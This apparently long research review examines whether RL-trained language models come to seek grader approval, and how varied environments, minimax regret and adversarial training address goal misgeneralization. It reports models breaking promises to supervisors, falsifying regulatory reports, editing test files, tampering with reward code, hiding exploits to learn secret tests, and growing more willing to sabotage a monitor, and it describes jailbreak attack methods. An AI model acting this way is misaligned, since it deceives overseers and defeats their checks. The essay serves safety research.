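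They therefore instilled the belief through training. In one experiment, they invented a world where OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model expanded this description into about 4,600 documents for each party, including news articles, memos and papers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party prefers but not how AI models behave, because a model could have just imitated that behaviour. Both copies then wrote programs for the same tasks, using prompts that did not mention anyone's preferences.

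Let $p_1$ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses comprehensions, and $p_2$ the share for the second copy. The gap is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make features comparable even when one is already very common or very rare. The researchers also report some results as differences in percentage points.

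The experiment includes an opposing party because a first attempt without one failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to please users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Giving users the opposite preference removes that explanation.

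A simple model shows what the gap measures. Suppose the model has an ordinary inclination $b$ towards comprehensions, and follows the grader and the other party with strengths $w_G$ and $w_D$, all in log-odds. The first copy's log-odds are then $b+w_G-w_D$ and the second copy's are $b-w_G+w_D$, so

$$\Delta=2(w_G-w_D).$$

The gap between the two copies excludes the model's ordinary inclination and any effect the documents have equally on both copies, so it only compares the influence of the two parties. A gap of zero could mean that the model follows both parties equally or ignores both. Even if the gap is large, something else, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, could influence the model more than the grader does.

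### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using three choices of coding style, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against each of the other three parties, and the calculated probability that it grew was essentially 1 in each case. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

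The grader's advantage over users clearly rose on short Python problems, but it more likely fell than rose when the tasks included an ethical dilemma.

Coding style is a low-stakes matter, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their "Broken Promises" task, a model needs a tool to finish a program, but it can get the permissions it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

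The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

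The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards completion changed little. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made the model mostly honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The model would therefore probably keep most of its promises if it expected an accurate grader that rewarded honesty. Results were similar on a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

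The promise task resembles situations described in the documents, so the belief was probably easier to apply there than it would be elsewhere. The early checkpoint also broke fewer promises under both beliefs than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. In the simple model, this would change $b$, which affects both rates but not the gap between them.

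They also tested two models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The table compares them with the original models by their average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops on short Python problems. It also includes the promise task.

| Model and behaviour | Comparison | Shift towards the grader, before | Shift towards the grader, after |
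|---|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking a promise | Early and late checkpoints | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, comprehensions or loops | Before and after learning to exploit tests | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, comprehensions or loops | Before and after learning to exploit tests | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the two models seem to have learned something broader than a single trick. But their rewards were wrong by design, so attending to the grader helped them in a way it wouldn't if the rewards were accurate.

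### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known aims. For each version, they instructed the model to serve one party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership) and kept the transcripts in which it did so. They then rewrote the model's reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own aim, and fine-tuned the version on the result. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, when the grader and users had opposite preferences between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader shifted by 81 points towards the grader's preference.

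The version trained to please users was less convincing because, on average, it still sided slightly with the grader against users on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, this version had learned its aim least well, and its training had moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but a measurement with a small built-in bias towards the grader would give the same result. Differences between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than any single gap, since a constant bias cancels out.

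Changes in the model other than reward-seeking could also widen the gap. The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents in its reasoning more often than the early one, even when the two reasoned at similar length. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But on each of the ten task sets added for the o3 tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, so the check rests on a small and unusual sample. Later checkpoints may also have come to associate coding style with graders more than with users. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this by making the grader's preference conflict with Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

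The documents may also fail to instil a real belief. The models that Jose and Stastny trained on synthetic documents defended the new belief when questioned, but the belief didn't protect them as intended in later training. The contrastive method requires less, because the belief only has to affect what the model does next. Training on such documents can also have side effects. Jose and Stastny found that theirs made a model somewhat more willing to sabotage a monitoring system, even before any reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for side effects on unrelated tasks.

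The researchers searched about 80,000 of their models' outputs and found only one in which a model raised the possibility that the planted information was a trick. The models could still have doubted the information without saying so. In a reply to a reader of Højmark and colleagues' post, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the claims don't fit with everything else they know.

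All the evidence of growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji tested Olmo 3 and found no such effect, so it may not occur in every run.

### Tampering with the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. By Turner's count, Claude changed the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

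Turner reads this as support for his prediction that models won't primarily optimize the reward signal. Claude had been nudged towards tampering and had the opportunity, but almost never did it. The result is evidence against a strong drive to maximize the score by any means. It is weaker evidence against wanting a high score at all, because a model that wanted one might still leave the code alone if it expected someone to notice or had learned not to edit such files. The result also concerns a 2024 model, and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then.

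A model can have a large contrastive gap and still rarely tamper with the scoring system. For example, a model that uses single quotation marks because it thinks the grader likes them is seeking reward, but it leaves the scoring system alone. The o3 results therefore do not refute Turner's prediction, which requires an attempt to influence the reward signal.

Those results also fall short of his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which must reliably choose reward over the task. In the promise task, the model breaks its word to complete the task. In the style tests, both kinds of program work. The o3 checkpoint that gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one comes closer, but the researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably the model behaves this way.

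Tampering can also occur without reward-seeking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes language models trained in four games with loopholes. Some models learned to alter a score field that the game had left exposed. Others copied text to score well on an automatic metric, overstated how likely their answers were to be correct, or behaved safely only in situations that resembled tests. Training rewarded these actions directly, so a model could learn them as habits without any general aim of satisfying graders. The shortcuts transferred to other settings, but only to a limited extent.

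In some of the games, ordinary measures of task performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut spread, so a developer watching only those measures would have seen nothing wrong. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning were also harder to remove than those learned by imitating another model. The loopholes were faults in the rewards, so accurate scoring would have prevented most of this. But the study gives another reason to doubt that good performance reveals a model's motive.

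### Evidence from released models

Højmark and colleagues tested some publicly available models. The original gpt-oss-120b, which had already been through safety training, shifted by 33 points towards the grader, while the original Kimi K2.5 barely shifted. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to a model from another company. They ran only the prompt-based test on GPT-5.5, and the result depended on a single added line.

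Using a monitor that reads internal activity, Anthropic found awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned a grader. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as quoted by a reader of Højmark and colleagues' post, unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some coding environments. This awareness usually seemed to be a passive expectation, but sometimes the model appeared to act in order to satisfy the grader.

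When Anthropic suppressed these internal representations, the model earned less reward, which suggests they had been helping it score well. The behaviours that declined were mostly habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies. The representations were also less active in deployment than in training. These results are evidence that the representations had a real but fairly shallow influence, at least on the behaviours Anthropic measured.

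The evaluation group METR found more worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. A reward-seeker would cheat this way, but a model could also have learned to do it as a technique that often works.

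### What this means for the four views

The o3 results are the best support so far for the view that capable policies come to aim at the grader's approval. That view predicts that policies will become more sensitive to the grader in particular, as the researchers found. It is not yet known whether accurate rewards would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the gap as a warning that a grader is rewarding something they didn't intend. If unintended rewards are the usual cause, the gap should grow less when the scores are right. Researchers could check this by running the same test on a model trained only on carefully verified rewards.

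Turner's account of reinforcement is consistent with a growing gap, since he accepts that training can strengthen a language model's existing thoughts about reward. In the o3 checkpoints, the reasoning that drew on the documents was almost entirely about the grader, and later checkpoints generally produced more of this reasoning. This looks like a habit of thought that training had reinforced. The results fit less well with the expectation that such a habit will stay minor, since it largely determined whether the late checkpoint kept its promise.

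Similar training apparently left Redwood's two models with different motives, which fits the view that many goals are compatible with the same rewards. Both models learned to edit test files, but the gpt-oss-120b model shifted 86 points towards the grader and the Kimi K2.5 model shifted only 15. The poor fit between Kimi K2.5 and documents about OpenAI may explain part of the difference. But Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

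Optimists can fairly object that nobody uses an o3 checkpoint without safety training, and that the effects Anthropic found in its own models were mostly superficial. But the findings mainly weaken the evidence optimists rely on, because a model that aims for approval will also try to do well on tests of honesty and safety. Højmark and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence from earlier work that safety training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

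## Whether more varied training environments close the gap

Broad training can fail to rule out proxy goals, although optimists rely on it to do so. The game CoinRun automatically generates levels with different obstacles. In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a policy that only ran and jumped to the right. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

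The 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but in every one, going right and getting the coin required the same actions. In the two-rule example, the gradient stays at zero no matter how many such levels there are.

Langosco and colleagues added the missing variety by training a series of agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random place. With random coins in just 2% of levels, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so better jumping alone doesn't explain the improvement.

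Irrelevant variety can even make the outcome worse, because the agent learns skills robust enough for it to pursue the wrong goal on new levels.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The 2% figure comes from one game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask more generally when training leaves room for a proxy goal. They treat an environment as a set of levels, such as mazes with the cheese in different places. Let $V(\pi,\ell)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\ell$ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

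$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell).$$

Regret is high on a level the policy could have solved but didn't. It is zero on an unsolvable level, because no policy could have done better.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible reward under the intended goal.

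Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, $D_{\text{train}}$. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the policy's worst-case regret across levels. No real training run finds the exact optimum, so both theorems allow an error of $\varepsilon$. Let $a$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $b$ their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing.

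The first theorem says that if $a\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi,D_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',D_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V(\pi,D_{\text{deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',D_{\text{deploy}})-bC.$$

Training on average reward can accept a policy with the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is smaller than the average loss that training tolerates. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Since distinguishing levels make up only a share $a$ of training, its average loss in training is at most $a$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $b$ of levels.

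The second theorem says that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, then for every mix $D$ of the available levels

$$V(\pi,D)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',D)-\varepsilon.$$

The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is on could act optimally on each one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most $\varepsilon$.

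Suppose the two-rule policy goes to the coin with probability $p$ and otherwise goes right, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training tolerates an error of 0.02. The policy's average regret is $0.01(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.01, so any value of $p$, including zero, is within tolerance when training on average reward. Its worst-case regret is $1-p$, so only policies with $p\ge 0.98$ are within tolerance under minimax regret. If the coin is always away from the right-hand end in deployment, a policy that is acceptable on average reward may earn nothing, while one that is acceptable under minimax regret earns at least 98% of the maximum. Training only on distinguishing levels also speeds up learning, reducing the time to get from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.9$ from about 2,700 steps to 27.

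The first theorem proves only that a proxy goal is possible. Whether training finds one depends on the learner's biases. The second theorem assumes a policy that does nearly as well as possible on every level, so we should expect that policy to do well in deployment. The hard part is training such a policy. The guarantee also covers only levels from the specified set, and it weakens if the policy can't tell which level it is on.

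### Three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of grid maze. The cheese usually lay in the top left corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of the earlier keys-and-chests game, in which most levels had three keys and ten chests, but distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

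Some agents trained on levels drawn at random from the fixed mix, a standard method called domain randomization. Others trained on levels chosen by estimated regret. One such method, prioritized level replay (PLR), stores the levels with the highest regret found so far and trains the agent on those. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

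Both methods require knowing how well the best policy would do on a level. In practice, they can take the best result the agent has achieved there and subtract its current average. The researchers compared this estimate with the exact answer, which they could calculate because the mazes were so small.

With random sampling, agents misgeneralized the goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The agents that failed still solved ordinary levels, but on distinguishing ones they used the same skills to go to the corner or the dish, or to collect more keys than they needed.

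The regret-based methods mostly worked at lower shares. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero. Based on the researchers' batch sizes, a full run of random sampling in the corner maze at the lowest share would include about 16 distinguishing levels out of some 1.6 million.

However, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in keys and chests when it used estimated regret. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom does well there by luck. Its best result so far therefore understates what is possible, and the method treats these levels as if the agent had little left to learn from them. ACCEL also multiplies the levels it favours, which seems to have made this error more harmful than it was for PLR.

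Training longer helped less than choosing better levels. In the dish maze, random sampling with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped failing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needs also depends on the network's biases. In the main experiments, the dish appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had a single channel, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. So developers can't assume that 2%, or any other share that is enough in one environment, will be enough in another.

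A simpler approach would be to train on the levels where the agent earns the least reward, without estimating regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and the agents failed everywhere, including on ordinary levels. In the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels the method stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. An agent can't earn any reward on such levels, so it learns nothing from them.

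The better methods still left blind spots. When the researchers placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, a trained agent missed it in some positions but found it in others.

### Finding the situations and scoring them

Developers can use these methods without knowing what the proxy goal is, but they must be able to train on situations that distinguish it from the intended goal once they find them, and the rewards in those situations must be reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

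An accurate reward model removes that second worry, but it doesn't provide the situations. In the mazes, someone had already written a program that could move the cheese. When ACCEL's edits included moving the cheese to a random place, it prevented the failure even if the original mix of levels contained no distinguishing ones. When its edits could change only things like the walls and the mouse's starting point, the mix had to include at least a few. Designers therefore don't need to guess which feature the agent relies on, but their generator must be able to change it.

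Developers also cannot calculate regret from an accurate reward model alone, because it scores only the outputs it receives, and regret also depends on the best output the policy could have given. A model from the maths experiment that nearly always chooses option A may score 0 on every attempt at a shuffled question. Regret estimated from the best score so far would then be 0, and a method like PLR would discard a question that the model needs to train on. An answer key easily fixes this, because a correct answer scores 1 and the regret is therefore the failure rate. For a summary or advice, nobody knows the highest achievable score. Developers could estimate it from the answers of people or other models, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate policy to estimate the maximum.

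Generating the situations is becoming easier. *Agent-World* (2026) trains language model agents across many synthesized environments and reports steadily rising rewards. *RLAnything* (2026) adapts both the environments and the reward model as the policy learns, and reports substantial gains on tasks unlike those in training. Such gains are weak evidence about the policy's goal, because a policy with a proxy goal would also improve on new tasks where pursuing the proxy still leads to success.

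Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that progress in AI will help, since a more capable system should be better at finding or constructing the rare situations where a policy does badly. That seems plausible for situations that a generator can already produce. But they tested only small mazes, and it is much less clear what the full set of levels would be for a general-purpose assistant.

### When developers can't train on distinguishing situations

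Developers sometimes have examples of new situations but no rewards for them. Armstrong and colleagues addressed this case in CoinRun with an algorithm that learns more than one candidate reward function from the same training data. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidates, one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end and one that rewarded getting the coin.

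The researchers then had a person look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one, which takes a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward, and then got the coin 71.7% of the time. In another version, the agent pursued the average of the two candidates, without a person choosing between them, and got the coin 65.4% of the time.

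Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than four-fold improvement because they count only the margin over the crude policy's 55.5%. Their agent beat that score by 16.2 percentage points, and the ordinary agent beat it by 3.6. Their subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, since the agent still missed over a quarter of the coins in the one game they tested. The result is also hard for others to check because their company keeps the algorithm proprietary.

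The agent trained on distinguishing levels, but without their rewards. An accurate reward model could have supplied those rewards without candidate goals or a human to choose among them. With such a reward model, the useful part of the method is its search for situations where candidate goals disagree. If two goals fit all the training rewards but score a situation differently, that situation distinguishes them, and developers could generate more like it.

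Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in the cheese maze to help a developer who can't change the training mazes. In those mazes, the cheese lay within a fixed-size region around the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they paused and gave GPT-4 samples of the agent's routes. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4's response included a warning that the agent might be learning to reach that location instead of the cheese.

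The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its routes. They fitted a reward model to GPT-4's preferences and finished training the agent in the original mazes, with this model as the only source of reward. Compared with an agent that kept the original reward throughout, the new agent found randomly placed cheese more often for seven of the region sizes and did about equally well for three others.

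The gain was largest for regions of size 4. There was no gain for size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. In those mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour, so a better judge has nothing to correct. For regions smaller than 4, the gain also disappeared when the researchers gave the original reward equal weight.

The maze's own reward was already correct, so in this experiment training with a less accurate grader produced a better goal. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese only 77% of the time, on a test where guessing would score about 50%. The goal probably improved because the original reward hardly penalized heading for the corner first. An agent that did so usually found the cheese nearby and still collected its 10 points. Nait El Barj and Sautory believe that their reward model penalized this habit. If so, it gave more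 weight to a difference between seeking the corner and seeking the cheese that already existed in the training mazes, which helps only when the mazes contain such a difference.

If no situation available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives, something other than the rewards has to keep the agent from pursuing the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two possibilities. A 2023 thesis by Giulio Starace tried to bias the learner towards the right goal by describing the task to the agent in words. Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. Asking for help depends on the agent noticing that something has changed, which may be hard in CoinRun because a level with a moved coin looks much like any other.

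### Whether variety favours reward-seeking

Varied training may also backfire by making reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied environments generally had this effect. The framework that Apollo Research and its co-authors published in December 2026 likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Spreading the same training over more tasks gives each narrow skill less practice, while a general strategy gets practice on all of them.

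This is compatible with the maze results because the two effects affect different alternatives to the intended goal. The table assumes that the reward model is accurate and that the policy predicts its scores correctly.

| What developers add to training | A proxy such as going right | Seeking the grader's approval | The intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More levels on which the proxy works | Keeps full reward | Keeps full reward | Keeps full reward |
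| Levels on which the proxy fails | Loses reward | Keeps full reward | Keeps full reward |
| Entirely different tasks | Of no use there | Useful there | Useful there |
| Tasks on which the policy wrongly believes that nobody is scoring it | Keeps full reward if it works there | Loses reward if the policy stops trying | Keeps full reward |

A policy that seeks approval and correctly predicts an accurate grader has no regret on any level that the grader scores. It therefore satisfies the minimax regret criterion, and the second theorem applies to it as much as to a policy with the intended goal. It is unclear how such a policy would behave when nobody computes a score, and training on reward can't include those situations. At most, developers can include scored tasks that the policy mistakes for unscored ones.

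Measurements by Soubki and colleagues support this way of thinking. They tracked features inside a language model while it learned school maths problems from reward. Whether a feature grew stronger or weaker was related to its initial correlation with reward, though the size and path of the change varied. Adding levels with moved coins makes going right correlate with failure, but under an accurate grader, no added level makes correct beliefs about what the grader rewards correlate with failure.

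More varied training environments should therefore remove narrow proxies fairly reliably if they include situations where those proxies fail, but still leave open whether the policy learns to pursue the grader's approval or the intended goal.

The evidence so far doesn't directly test the effect of variety. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, and vigji found no such growth in Olmo 3, but each result compares earlier and later versions of a model from one training process, not runs with more and fewer kinds of environment. *Physics of RL* outlines a direct test, in which researchers would fine-tune language models to start with different tendencies to reason about reward, then train them on larger and smaller sets of environments. If the prediction is right, the more environments a model trains on, the weaker the starting tendency should need to be for reward-seeking to become dominant.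 The result would apply to accurate reward models only if the graders had no exploitable errors, since exploits would favor reward-seeking however varied the environments were.

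## Whether adversarial prompts close the gap

In the mazes, the search for distinguishing levels worked only if the level generator could produce them. For a language model, the situations are mostly prompts, and another language model can write a huge variety of them. Adversarial training uses this. An attacker searches for prompts on which the policy does badly, developers train the policy on them, and a new attacker searches again.

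### Measuring how far the policy falls short

With an accurate reward model, the attacker can look for the prompts $x$ with the largest gap

$$g(x)=r(x,y_{\text{alt}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $y_{\text{alt}}$ is an alternative output from a person, another model or the policy itself. The gap can't exceed the policy's regret on that prompt, because the best possible output scores at least as high as $y_{\text{alt}}$. An attacker that looked only for low scores would mostly turn up prompts that nobody could answer well, like the unsolvable mazes.

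When the gap is positive, the policy must sometimes write an output that scores below $y_{\text{alt}}$. An accurate reward model ranks outputs correctly, so this output is in fact worse than $y_{\text{alt}}$, and no person has to label it. The same reward model then provides the scores for training on the prompt.

In the maths experiment, a correct answer scored 1, and Llama 3.1-8B got 31% of the shuffled questions right, so its average score was 0.69 below that of an alternative that is always correct. An attacker that could reorder the options would therefore find the habit of choosing A very quickly. But if the policy always chose A, the alternative answer would have to come from outside the policy, as it would when estimating regret.

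In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used a similar search to improve a model's general quality. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and estimated the gap as the best score minus either the worst or the average. They picked prompts with probability proportional to this gap, had a language model write variations on them, and trained the policy on the results.

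The test used Gemma-2-9B, which had already been trained on 10,000 prompts. One round of the search raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, from 51.6% to 60.1%. Training instead on a new batch of mostly human-written prompts raised it to 59.8%. The choice of prompts mattered, since writing variations on prompts picked uniformly gave 57.5%, and favouring the prompts with the smallest gaps gave 52.3%. These results are good evidence that a reward model can direct the search for useful prompts, but weaker evidence about proxy goals, because the alternative responses were the policy's own samples and comparing them would not reveal a habit that the policy never breaks.

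### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose the reward model's score is $r(x,y)+e(x,y)$, where $r$ is now the correct score and $e$ is an error. The attacker then maximizes

$$g(x)+e(x,y_{\text{alt}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(x,y)\big].$$

An adversarial search will favour prompts on which the reward model overrates the alternative or underrates the policy's output. Suppose that, among a million candidate prompts, the policy really fails on 1,000, with a gap of 0.5, and does well on another 100 where a reward model error creates an apparent gap of 1. The reward model is right on 99.99% of the prompts, yet the top 100 search results are all errors, and training on them would make the policy worse. Errors also make up a growing share of the results as training removes the real failures.

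Ye and colleagues assume a fixed, correct reward model, but warn that new prompts can fall outside the range it was trained on, so it too may need further training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues more broadly that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, which would include the helper models that most alignment schemes rely on. Developers can guard against this by having people check the prompts with the largest apparent gaps before training on them. This brings back some human labelling, but the effort is well spent because each of these prompts shows a mistake by either the policy or the reward model.

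### From random tests to a deliberate search

Christiano proposed adversarial training to prevent behaviour that is rare but unacceptable. He counts honest mistakes and doing nothing useful as acceptable, so this standard is easier to meet than always doing well. Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which also considers how much ordinary testing can achieve.

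Suppose a policy has behaved acceptably on $n$ random prompts and will face $m$ more from the same distribution. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance of at least one failure among the new prompts is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million successful tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 prompts, 50% over the next million and 99.9% over the next billion. Random testing therefore gives good assurance only if the policy will face far fewer prompts in use than in testing, and both sets of prompts come from the same distribution.

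In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research deliberately searched for a model's failures. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers assumed that people could reliably recognize an injury but could not check every output in deployment. Human judgment therefore served as an accurate reward model that is impractical to run all the time, and the classifier was the system they attacked and retrained.

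The researchers ran three rounds of attack. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased them, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They kept the total number of examples the same so that any improvement would come from the kind of data.

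| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |

Random tests are a poor guide here, as the last row shows. The two classifiers looked equally good on about 100,000 ordinary passages, although one was twice as hard to fool. A researcher who rated the remaining failures without knowing which classifier they came from also judged them to be milder.

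Still, a determined person could break the final classifier in under half an hour. Redwood later added a note to its announcement, which TYPE III AUDIO reposted, saying that its tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". If every further programme of this size doubled the time again, a contractor would need a working year to find a failure after about twelve more programmes, and the examples would cost more each time. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so many of its mistakes may have come from poor comprehension.

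### Attackers that learn

Language models can now write adversarial prompts. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote a request to get a harmful answer, the defender responded, and a judge model scored the exchange. The game was zero-sum, and both roles improved through reinforcement learning.

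If a game between an attacker who chooses prompts and a defender who responds reaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the defender's response to every prompt is provably safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful response scores below 0. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. No prompt can bring its score below 0, because the attacker would then switch to that prompt.

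The theorem does not guarantee useful answers. If the attacker sends only requests that are best refused, a defender that also refuses harmless requests is still at equilibrium, because those refusals also score 0 and give the attacker nothing to gain. Searching for the largest gap would reveal this problem, since a helpful answer to a harmless request would score much higher than a refusal. Liu, Jiang and colleagues address it by also having the attacker disguise harmless requests as harmful ones, and rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses them.

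Training against an attacker that kept learning reduced harmful answers more than training on a fixed set of attacks. On a benchmark of adversarial requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time at first, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play, in which the attacker and defender both learn. The defender has to keep learning too for the attacks to stay varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

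The researchers then attacked the same model with three methods that had played no part in its training.

| Attack method | Success before self-play | Success after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Automated optimization of one prompt | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| Planned conversation over several turns | 76.0% | 66.0% |

The defence carried over best to single-prompt attacks, the kind used in training. These improvements don't seem to come from overfitting to the training judge, because other judges scored these tests.

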